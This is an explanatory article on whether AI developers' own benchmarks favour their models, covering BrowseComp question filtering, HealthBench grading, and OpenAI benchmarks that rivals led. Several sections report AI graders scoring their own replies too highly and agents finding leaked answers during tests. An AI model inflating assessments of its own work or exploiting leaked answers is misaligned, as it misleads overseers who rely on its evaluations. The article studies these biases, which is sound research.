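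Later research also suggests that practice on search questions carries over to other work. *SearchArt* (2026) trained a search model on artificial tasks with verified answers. Its score rose by 12.3 points on a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp and by 7.9 points, about 18% of its starting score, on DeepResearch Bench, which requires whole reports. This was a different model more than a year later, so the result doesn't show how much of Deep Research's score came from familiarity with the format.

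OpenAI had a head start on the format of the test it then used to measure its own search product, though there is nothing wrong with training such a product to search.

### Filtering out what the author's models can do

BrowseComp's screening process puts OpenAI's own models at a disadvantage. According to InfoQ, trainers verified that GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of Deep Research could not solve the questions, and that the answer didn't appear on the first page of results for five different Google searches. They revised or rejected questions that were too easy.

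Suppose trainers write 1,000 questions and discard the 400 that an early version of the developer's product solves. The finished product can solve those 400 and 200 more. A rival's product with different strengths can also solve 600 of the original 1,000, but 300 of those are questions the trainers discarded and 300 are questions they kept.

| Model | Score on all 1,000 questions | Score on the 600 that remain |
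|---|---|---|
| Developer's early version | 40% | 0% |
| Developer's finished product | 60% | 33% |
| Rival's product | 60% | 50% |

The two finished products are equally good, but after filtering the rival leads by 17 points. More generally, if the early version solves a share *e* of the candidate questions, and the rival solves a share *r* of the discarded ones, the developer's handicap is

*e*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *e*).

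This assumes that the finished products are equally good overall and that the developer's product can still do everything its early version could. In the example, the handicap is 0.4 × 0.25 / 0.6, or about 17 percentage points. It would be just over one point if the early version had solved only 5% of the candidate questions, and zero if the rival could also solve all the discarded questions.

The real filter was less strict than the one in the example. The trainers had checked the questions against o1, yet o1 still scored 9.9%. A model that solves a question one time in three will usually fail if it is tested only once, so many questions that a model can sometimes answer will pass the filter. The handicap for Deep Research was therefore probably smaller.

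In the example, filtering also makes the developer's progress look like 33 points instead of 20. OpenAI's launch comparison included no rival models that could benefit from the handicap, but it did include GPT-4o and o1, whose scores were low partly because the trainers had used those models to filter the questions. Filtering can't explain the whole gap, though. GPT-4.5 scored only 0.9% without a browser, and InfoQ doesn't name it among the models used as filters.

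### Whether a rival would have won in 2025

Other researchers tested some of the products missing from OpenAI's comparison. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), released in the same month as BrowseComp, applied the same backwards method to 289 questions about the Chinese-language web. It covered more than 20 models and search products, including Perplexity's research mode, xAI's Grok-3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao. OpenAI's Deep Research came first with 42.9%, and only a handful of systems scored above 20%.

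The project included collaborators from Alibaba and ByteDance, which had their own systems in the test, so any employer bias would probably have worked against OpenAI. OpenAI hadn't written the questions, which makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation. But *BrowseComp-ZH* has nearly the same format as BrowseComp, so it doesn't remove the advantage of training on that format.

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the University of Waterloo in Canada, gave every model the same documents and search tool in August 2025. These were the results with the better of two search tools:

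| Model | Developer | Correct answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 36.8% | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 28.7% | 6.0 |

OpenAI's two reasoning models won easily, and they also searched at least twice as often as the others. One would expect this persistence from a model trained on BrowseComp-style tasks, but it is also a large part of being good at research. GPT-4.1 did no better than Anthropic's models, so the questions don't seem to favour all OpenAI models.

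The test may have favoured o3 and its relatives in other ways. The researchers used o3 to find the web pages that supported each official answer, and dropped 124 questions for which it failed. They also ran o3 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. Raising the effort of gpt-oss-120B, a smaller OpenAI model, from low to high increased its score from 25% to 43%. A lead of more than 25 points probably wouldn't disappear in a fairer setup, but it might well shrink.

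OpenAI would therefore probably have won a comparison with its rivals in April 2025, but readers of the launch results couldn't have known that at the time. Testing competing products would have been inconvenient, because each question can take many minutes and many searches. *BrowseComp-ZH* did this with 289 questions, and *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) cut BrowseComp to 120 questions to make it affordable for academic laboratories. OpenAI could have tested rival products on a similar sample.

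### How rivals caught up

Google passed OpenAI's published scores in February 2026. Steel.dev gives the following results, nearly all of them self-reported:

| Reported | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 77.9% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 85.9% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 82.7% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 90.1% |
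| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 88.0% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 90.4% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 91.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 90.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 91.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also reached about 84%, ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro. By the autumn, the gap between the leaders was smaller than the margin of error, with GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Opus 5 by about nine questions out of 1,266.

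Several agents working together can score higher than one. OpenAI reported 92.2% for four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts them first on Steel.dev's list as of mid-October 2026. But Anthropic reported 93.3% for a team of agents running Claude Mythos 5, according to R&D World (2026). Steel.dev ranks Mythos 5 by its single-agent score and mentions the higher score only in a note, so which company is first depends on how the list treats team scores.

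OpenAI now includes its rivals in its BrowseComp results. In its table for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI leads Claude Opus 5 by less than a point. This comparison is much more informative than the one from 2025, but the table gives each model's best score at any effort setting, so it doesn't show how the models compare on an equal budget.

Which model scores highest can depend on the budget the models are given. OpenRouter's *BrowseComp*, from a company that gives customers access to many developers' models, tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the same search engines and the same limits on search turns. In these runs, the models saw only excerpts from search results and couldn't open full pages.

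| Search engine | Turns allowed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1 | 35.8% | 46.3% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 66.5% | 65.2% |
| Perplexity | 25 | 89.0% | 82.4% |
| Exa | 1 | 29.4% | 46.7% |
| Exa | 5 | 52.5% | 60.1% |
| Exa | 25 | 82.2% | 77.8% |

OpenAI's model was clearly better with one turn and Anthropic's was clearly better with 25, so either company could truthfully publish a comparison that its own model wins. Claude Opus 5 cost about twice as much per question in its best run ($0.99 against $0.50). The runs used different numbers of questions, from 567 to 1,241 at 25 turns, so small differences in their results mean little.

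Leaked answers make recent scores somewhat less reliable. OpenAI distributes BrowseComp in encrypted form, but an agent with web access may still come across a page that contains a question and its answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) calls this search-time contamination, because the model finds the answer during the test rather than in its training data. The effect was small in at least one case, where Anthropic found three more "unintended solutions" in Claude Opus 4.6's results and lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. That correction covers only the cases Anthropic detected, and other developers may not check as carefully.

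The success of Google, Anthropic and Moonshot shows that OpenAI didn't write a test only its own models could do well on. It is much weaker evidence about the original comparison, because by the time Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead, rivals had known the format for ten months and could train for it as OpenAI had.

Specialised training seems to raise BrowseComp scores considerably. In September 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reported 84.0% for AREX-2, a research agent it made by further training a fairly small Alibaba model. Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 84.3% in May. AREX-2 can take up to 1,500 turns on a question, so its training doesn't account for its whole score. But if a small model can nearly match a leading one this way, some of Deep Research's lead in April 2025 may have come from OpenAI's head start with the format.

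## HealthBench and o3: writing the marking scheme and supplying the grader

OpenAI had more control over the marking of HealthBench than of FrontierMath or BrowseComp, whose questions have short, definite answers. HealthBench marks free-form replies against written criteria, and OpenAI organised the writing of those criteria and supplied the AI model that applies them. When it released the benchmark in May 2025, its own model o3 scored highest.

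Critics suspect that the criteria reward the kind of reply OpenAI's models tend to write, and that the grader scores models from its own company too highly. Neither possibility seems to explain all of OpenAI's lead, because GPT-5 has also led on a medical test with criteria from outside OpenAI, and on HealthBench when most of the graders came from outside OpenAI. But GPT-5 scores its own HealthBench replies 4 to 5 points too high, which is enough to decide a close ranking.

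### How a reply earns its score

HealthBench's 5,000 conversations are in 49 languages, and each ends with a message the model must answer. The 262 physicians who worked with OpenAI wrote 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) give two examples. One criterion adds 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. In the 3,611 questions they used, about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

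The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checks whether the reply meets each criterion. The reply's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total possible.

Suppose a conversation has four criteria: three worth +7, +5 and +8, and one worth −6 for making a harmful statement. The highest possible total is 7 + 5 + 8 = 20. A reply that meets all of them except the +5 gets 7 + 8 − 6 = 9 points, or 45%. If the grader also marks the +5 as met, the reply gets 14 points, or 70%. If it marks the +5 as unmet but misses the harmful statement, the reply gets 15 points, or 75%.

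A single verdict usually matters less than this because most conversations have more criteria. Random mistakes also largely cancel out over 5,000 conversations. A grader distorts the ranking when its mistakes tend to help some models more than others.

### The launch ranking and the first objections

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, o3 scored 60%, xAI's Grok 3 scored 54%, Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 52%, and the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 32%. TechRound, which identifies Google's model as Gemini 2.5 Pro, adds that the model was accurate but lost marks for incomplete replies in complex situations.

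OpenAI also reported that o3 and GPT-4.1 did better than physicians writing without AI help. GPT-4.1 was the grader in this comparison, so it marked its own replies against the physicians'. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI graders preferred AI-written clinical answers to human ones, largely because of their length and wording. In one experiment, long answers kept their high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. The comparison with physicians is therefore probably less reliable than the one between AI models, which write in more similar styles.

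People noticed the conflict of interest immediately. In a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News that included programmertote (2025), one commenter asked whether it wasn't an "obvious conflict of interest" for a model's maker to create the benchmark, and suggested giving the job to a separate entity under OpenAI's non-profit. Another didn't mind the benchmark but disliked seeing charts in which Gemini and Claude did worse than o3 on a measure OpenAI had "just made up".

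A third commenter pointed out that o3's lead was within the margin of error on some measures, and considered this a poor result for a company on its own test. A small lead could mean that OpenAI hadn't slanted the test, or that o3 would have lost on a fairer one.

### Who decided what counts as a good reply

Physicians wrote the criteria, so HealthBench doesn't simply reflect the preferences of OpenAI's engineers. But OpenAI's choices can still affect the ranking. It selected the conversations, partly for difficulty, and designed the test to score accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and instruction following.

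The marks for completeness probably favour models that write long replies. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to test the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The overviews averaged 283 words and earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness. In Ansari and colleagues' experiments, which used other medical questions, AI graders ranked an answer 1.31 places higher out of eight when it was twice as long. Giving accuracy more weight might therefore have put Gemini 2.5 Pro closer to o3. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the weights to favour o3, and a patient may well be better off with a complete answer.

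Another design choice is how to score dangerous advice. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark, calls HealthBench's scoring compensatory because good content can make up for bad. The reply in the example above kept 45% despite its harmful statement. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule, under which one catastrophic error fails the whole answer. That rule probably wouldn't have hurt OpenAI, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost no such errors in the *GAPS* tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 made more of them as the questions got harder.

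Other critics object that HealthBench relies more on physicians' opinions than on clinical guidelines, which have usually gone through a formal review of the evidence. A single physician may be out of date or follow local habits. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite an argument by Mutisya and colleagues that relying on physicians' opinions may increase disagreement about what a good answer is. *GAPS* also calls hand-written criteria subjective.

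Some evidence counters this criticism, at least for HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared the benchmark's 1,135 criteria with guidelines. It excluded 150 that weren't about clinical matters and found that the guidelines supported 881 of the remaining 985 (89%) and contradicted 28. A Google model did most of the matching, and the paper gives 86% as a cautious figure to allow for errors.

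Most of the criteria in the newer version therefore reflect more than personal opinion. But a guideline can support a criterion without establishing whether it should be worth 3 points or 9. The 150 criteria that *Position* set aside concern things like formatting and asking for missing information, where a company's preferred style could matter most.

A better test for a slanted rubric is whether OpenAI's models still lead when somebody else writes the criteria. *GAPS* has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria, which its software generated from an American lung cancer guideline. GPT-5 came first at all four levels of difficulty. On questions about what to do for a particular patient, it scored 0.68, against 0.42 for Claude Opus 4. The team included researchers from Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, whose own model was in the comparison, so they had no obvious reason to favour OpenAI. However,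 the test covers only one disease.

Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues got a less favourable result for OpenAI in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. According to the study's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer complained of "unavoidable epistemic circularity", because OpenAI had made the benchmark, the grader and one of the top models. In response, the team collected 100 real questions from clinicians at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. Twelve clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them.

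| Model | Average clinician rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |

None of the differences between these three models was statistically significant, although GPT-5.2 had the highest score of any model on HealthBench. This is consistent with HealthBench slightly favouring OpenAI's models, but there are other explanations. The new test was small, all three models scored near the top of the scale, and the clinicians often gave the same answer slightly different ratings. The new test also used different questions from HealthBench, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the marking scheme.

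### How closely GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians

OpenAI checked its grader by having physicians mark some of the same replies. The data that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians, measured by macro-F1, was 0.709, where 1 is perfect.

Macro-F1 prevents a grader from scoring well by always giving the more common verdict. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with them in 77% of cases. F1 measures how well a grader identifies one verdict, counting both missed cases and false alarms. This grader would have an F1 of 0.87 for "met" but 0 for "not met", because it would never give that verdict. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, or about 0.44.

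Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a random sample of 3,000 examples and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1. The physicians' agreement with one another was slightly lower, at 0.681. The result supports OpenAI's figure, and GPT-4.1 seems to be about as good a substitute for a physician in grading as another physician.

The physicians themselves, however, disagreed in 22.5% of the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas studied, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. The particular case explained 81.8% of the variation in verdicts and the physician's identity only 2.4%, so the disagreement was not mainly due to some physicians being stricter than others. Physicians tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies and to split over borderline ones. A biased grader could therefore favour its developer's models in borderline cases without often contradicting a clear medical consensus.

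The check also covers only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. It doesn't directly test how GPT-4.1 handles the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

### Why good agreement can hide favouritism

A grader can agree with physicians equally often on every model and still favour one model. Suppose it marks ten models on 1,000 equally weighted criteria each, and physicians would say that every model meets 600. The grader makes 200 mistakes per model. For nine of the models, it wrongly marks criteria as met as often as it wrongly marks them as unmet. For the model from its own company, most of the mistakes are criteria wrongly marked as met, so that model scores higher than the others.

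| | Each of the other nine models | The grader's own company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met, according to physicians | 600 | 600 |
| Met, but the grader rejects them | 100 | 50 |
| Not met, but the grader accepts them | 100 | 150 |
| Agreement with physicians | 80% | 80% |
| Score | 60% | 70% |

The grader gives its own company's model ten extra points, yet its agreement with physicians is 80% for all ten models. Its macro-F1 over all the verdicts is 0.791, compared with 0.792 if it had treated every model alike. A check of average agreement would almost certainly miss this bias, so researchers have to compare the grader's mistakes on its own company's replies with its mistakes on everyone else's.

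### Measuring self-preference

A model that gives itself the highest score may simply have written the best answer, so researchers need some independent measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. They had nine models answer 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers, and three trained people rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and correctness. The same nine models then graded all the answers. In simplified form, the analysis treats a grader's score as

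*s* = *a* + *b* × (human rating) + *γ* (if the answer is its own) + *λ* (if it comes from a related model),

where *a* reflects how lenient the grader is and *b* how closely it follows the human ratings. Self-preference is *γ*, the extra credit a grader gives its own answer over an equally good one. Favouritism towards related models is *λ*.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own answers, and GPT and Claude graders also favoured models from their own families. Meta's Llama 3 8B graded its own answers more harshly than others'. The effects were small, but so were the gaps between the best models. GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores differed by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the size of the self-preference. The method depends on the human raters, so if a model's answers were better in a way they missed, the analysis would count the grader's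 approval as bias.

For o3's launch score, favouritism towards related models matters more than self-preference in the strict sense, because the grader was GPT-4.1 rather than o3.

Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, studied newer models and medical questions. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answered 620 questions that physicians had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers took

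(average rank from the other seven graders) − (rank from its own author).

If the other graders ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the difference is 2. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other graders did, by 1.22 places on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra had the strongest bias, at 2.94 and 2.22 places. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.68.

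Removing the grading criteria barely changed the average, which was 1.26 places. Showing the graders who wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. The models therefore seem to rank answers higher for matching their own style or way of reasoning rather than for carrying their name, so hiding the names won't solve the problem.

These figures may overstate the risk for HealthBench, where the grader marks each reply separately instead of ranking them. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers well above where other graders ranked them, but scored them 0.75 points lower than the others did on a 5-point scale. The low scores may just be because it marks strictly. Physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet clear whether models ranked their own answers less accurately than other graders did.

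Studies outside general medicine have had mixed results on whether models favour themselves or their own families when grading. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, had eleven open models grade one another's answers to questions about images, producing 1.74 million judgements. Every model favoured itself, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 for the smallest model. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of graders favouring their own families. Changing the grader altered the benchmark's comparisons between models only slightly more than rerunning the test did.

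### Regrading HealthBench with other companies' models

In the most relevant study, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models from five families answer and grade all of HealthBench. Their reference was the majority vote of five graders, one each from Google, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. They measured how far each grader's scores differed from the reference scores, then subtracted that grader's average difference across all twelve models to correct for how strict it was overall.

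| Grader | Developer | Extra points for its own replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Google | +10.9 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | +4.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | +2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | +1.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B | Alibaba | +0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI | −1.1 |

GPT-5 had the largest bias of any leading model. When the panel judged that a reply failed a criterion, GPT-5 was 54% more likely to accept it anyway if GPT-5 had written it than if another company's model had. The figure was still 38% when Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 only with models of similar quality.

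The bias was strongest for criteria about communication, global health and emergency referrals, and for negative criteria, which subtract points. A grader that misses a fault in its own reply therefore scores it too high, as in the worked example, where missing the 6-point deduction raised the score from 45% to 75%.

GPT-5 still came first when the panel did the grading. It scored 71.2%, and the best model from another company, Qwen 3 235B, scored 60.5%. That lead is more than twice the 4-point bonus GPT-5 gets from being its own grader, so self-preference can't account for it. One of the panel's five graders was from OpenAI, but it could not win a vote alone. However, the comparison did not include Google's Gemini models or xAI's Grok, and a 4-point bonus could easily change the order of models with closer scores.

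The study's twelve graders didn't include GPT-4.1, HealthBench's official grader, so it doesn't measure that model's bias. It does give some idea of how an OpenAI grader might treat another OpenAI model. GPT-5 scored gpt-oss-120B 1.5 points too low, and gpt-oss-120B scored GPT-5 2.0 points too low. But GPT-5 wrongly accepted failed criteria more often for gpt-oss-120B than for other companies' models. A model can benefit from such errors and still score too low, because the grader may also wrongly reject good content.

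Grok 3 deserved first place at the launch only if GPT-4.1's grading favoured o3 over it by more than 6 points. That is possible but seems unlikely, given how GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B graded each other. The most direct way to find out would be to regrade the original replies from o3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which none of these studies did.

After the reviewer's complaint, Vishwanath and colleagues also replaced GPT-4.1 with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which voted on replies to 500 HealthBench prompts. GPT-5.2 still scored highest, but its own vote could decide the result whenever the other two disagreed. The reviewer called the panel a reasonable fix but said that some circularity remained, and wanted the clinicians' ratings to be the main evidence.

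*Judging the Judges* (2026) found another way a grader can favour its own company. Its researchers trained several versions of a model, rewarding each with a different AI grader's marks. They scored the versions' replies to 3,931 English HealthBench prompts with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then regraded the same replies with GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The version trained on GPT-4o's marks fell from 33.5% to 28.5%, while the one trained on marks from the Chinese model DeepSeek-v3.1 fell only from 33.8% to 33.2%. The overall ranking stayed similar, but the DeepSeek version moved from fourth place to second.

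A model can learn to give answers that one company's graders mark highly, even if a different company made the model. A developer that trains its models on marks from its own graders could gain this kind of advantage on its own benchmark without intending to.

Regrading is much less informative when both graders come from the same company. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reached the same conclusions with o3 as with GPT-4.1, which suggests that its results don't depend on one model's quirks. But OpenAI made both graders, so they could share a bias towards its models.

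### HealthBench Professional and the rivals' scores

OpenAI released two smaller sets with the original benchmark. HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several physicians had endorsed, and HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that were especially difficult for models. In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases covering clinical advice, paperwork and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each case, according to Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*.

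These were the main scores at its launch, as given in Tokenfeed's *AI beats doctors at their own jobs* and Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional* (2026):

| System | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | OpenAI | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 43.8 |
| Physicians with web access and no time limit | – | 43.7 |
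| Grok 4.2 | xAI | 36.1 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians won by a wide margin, but the test was built from conversations that physicians had with that product. This resembles the use of BrowseComp to test Deep Research. The result is good evidence that the product handles the tasks OpenAI designed it for, but weaker evidence that it would beat a rival's medical tool, because the table doesn't include one.

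The general-purpose models were much closer. GPT-5.4, which was also the grader, led Claude Opus 4.7 by only 1.1 points. If its grading favoured its own answers as much as GPT-5's did on the original benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 would have come out ahead with a neutral grader. But OpenAI had also chosen cases partly because its own leading models did poorly on them, which would have worked against GPT-5.4. Without a regrade by another company's model, it's unclear which effect was larger.

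OpenAI did correct for another possible bias by adjusting HealthBench Professional scores for length, so a model gains less by writing more. But OpenAI still has one advantage, because it uses these tests to guide its own work. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists both HealthBench and HealthBench Professional among the evaluations the company uses to measure its models' progress in health.

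Even so, Anthropic has since reported a higher score than OpenAI's. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* gives 66.0 for Claude Fable 5, while LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* gives 60.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's criteria evidently don't prevent another company's model from doing very well. But the 66.0 is Anthropic's own figure, and LLM Stats lists no independently verified results for the benchmark. The two companies may also have used different settings or adjusted for length differently, so the 5.5-point gap is only a rough guide to which model is better.

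## Whether developers' own models come out ahead across many benchmarks

OpenAI's models led on HealthBench at its release, but they lost to Anthropic's on SWE-Lancer, PaperBench and GDPval, which OpenAI also wrote. It is hard to say whether developers' models do better on average on their own benchmarks, because no published study seems to compare them with other developers' models across many such benchmarks. The closest studies find little or no average advantage, but they measure slightly different things.

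### Measuring an own-test advantage

One way to measure how much a benchmark favours its author is to compare the developer's lead there with its leads on other people's tests of the same skill:

own-test advantage = (lead on its own test) − (average lead on others' tests).

A lead here is the developer's score minus the average score of its rivals, so it is negative if the developer is behind. Take three invented developers:

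| Developer | Lead on its own test | Average lead on others' tests | Own-test advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +12 points | +6 points | +6 points |
| Y | −2 points | −10 points | +8 points |
| Z | +5 points | +9 points | −4 points |

Y has the largest advantage even though it lost on its own test. Z won on its own test, but by less than it usually wins elsewhere.

One benchmark is rarely enough to establish an advantage. Suppose X led by 3, 6 and 9 points on three outside tests, an average of 6. If leads normally vary this much, X's lead on a fourth, unbiased test would still differ from that average by 6 points or more over a fifth of the time.

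The outside tests also need to cover the same skill as the developer's benchmark. If a rival's models are unusually good at coding, comparing a developer's coding benchmark with outside tests of general knowledge would make the benchmark look less favorable to the developer's models than it is.

### Three OpenAI benchmarks that Anthropic led

SWE-Lancer, from early 2025, consists of about 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork, worth $1 million in total. Depending on the job, the model must either write code or choose between human developers' proposals, as a manager would. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks, and beat OpenAI's o1 in every category.

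According to Ben's Bites' *SWE-Lancer*, Claude would have earned $403,000, against $380,000 for o1 and $304,000 for GPT-4o. Claude's lead over o1 is thin, because the jobs range from $50 to $32,000 and one of the largest is worth more than the $23,000 gap. OpenAI left out o3, which it had announced but not yet released.

OpenAI's *PaperBench* tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) wrote its 8,316 marking criteria with help from an author of each paper. In their main experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, while no other model reached 10%. OpenAI's o3-mini graded the attempts, but any bias towards o1 was too small to put it ahead of Claude.

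The models' ranking changed with the scaffold. The main scaffold let a model stop at any time, and every model except Claude often stopped early. A second scaffold made the models use all their time and prompted them to work in small steps.

| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model may stop early | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| The model must use all its time | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Starace and colleagues concluded that the second scaffold's prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They suspected that Claude would have stayed ahead if they had changed only the first scaffold's rule about stopping. In the abstract, they ranked Claude first with 21.0%, although o1's 24.4% was higher and OpenAI could truthfully have advertised o1 as the winner. The team had also wanted to test the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic's rate limits prevented it.

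GDPval's 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck, cover 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare unlabelled work from AI models and humans on a public subset of 220 tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the human's or better. It did especially well on appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. OpenAI could have tried to favour GPT-5 by telling the experts to ignore formatting.

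The comparison wasn't perfectly even. OpenAI ran Claude through Anthropic's own app to use a new file-creation feature, and gave its own models web search and a code interpreter. The experts may also have recognised some models, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work and layout raised its win rate by 5 percentage points, but Patwardhan and colleagues reported this as a separate experiment and left Claude first in the main results.

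A developer can lose on its own test and still have an advantage on it, as Y does in the invented example, so it helps to know how strong the models were in general. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. It scores o1 at 2.28 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the version tested in PaperBench, at 1.97. GPT-5 scored 2.65 and Claude Opus 4, the predecessor of Opus 4.1, scored 2.26.

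By this measure, OpenAI had the stronger general model each time and still lost to Claude, which suggests that OpenAI's models did worse on its own benchmarks than their general capability would predict. Claude's strength in coding may fully explain the SWE-Lancer and PaperBench results. That is less likely for GDPval, which covers many kinds of office work. However, the capability scores lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and may miss skills such as making a good slide deck. Although it is only one benchmark, GDPval is probably the best single piece of evidence against a general tilt towards developers' own models.

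### Benchmarks that their authors led

OpenAI has won on its own tests too. Deep Research came first on BrowseComp, though the launch comparison included no rivals. These are the leaders on five OpenAI benchmarks that did include rivals at release:

| Benchmark | First at release | Developer | How answers were marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Software tests and real managers' choices |
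| PaperBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | OpenAI's o3-mini with a rubric |
| GDPval | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | Human experts |
| HealthBench | o3 | OpenAI | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a rubric |
| HealthBench Professional | ChatGPT for Clinicians | OpenAI | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a rubric |

Of the five benchmarks, OpenAI's models came first on only two, both graded by one of its own models. Both were also health benchmarks, and OpenAI's models have done well on other people's health tests. The wins may therefore reflect the grading or the models' ability in health, and five benchmarks are too few to tell which. The five are also far from a complete record, since OpenAI highlighted ten of its own benchmarks in 2025 alone. People may be more likely to remember the benchmarks on which a company's own models lost, because that result is more surprising.

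Companies that sell software for reading documents seem to do better on their own tests. Artifex, which sells such software, gives two innocent reasons in its blog post *The Benchmark Creator Is Almost Always on the Podium*. A team often writes a benchmark because existing ones overlook a problem it cares about, and it has usually built its product to solve the same problem. The makers of LlamaParse, for example, criticised two popular benchmarks before publishing their own. A team also knows the best settings for its own product and has little reason to look for a competitor's.

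Either reason could give a developer's product a real advantage on the developer's own test without any dishonesty. But a top-three finish is weak evidence of such an advantage, because a product picked at random from a field of ten has a 30% chance of one. A product that finishes in the top three on its developer's test may also do well on competitors' tests.

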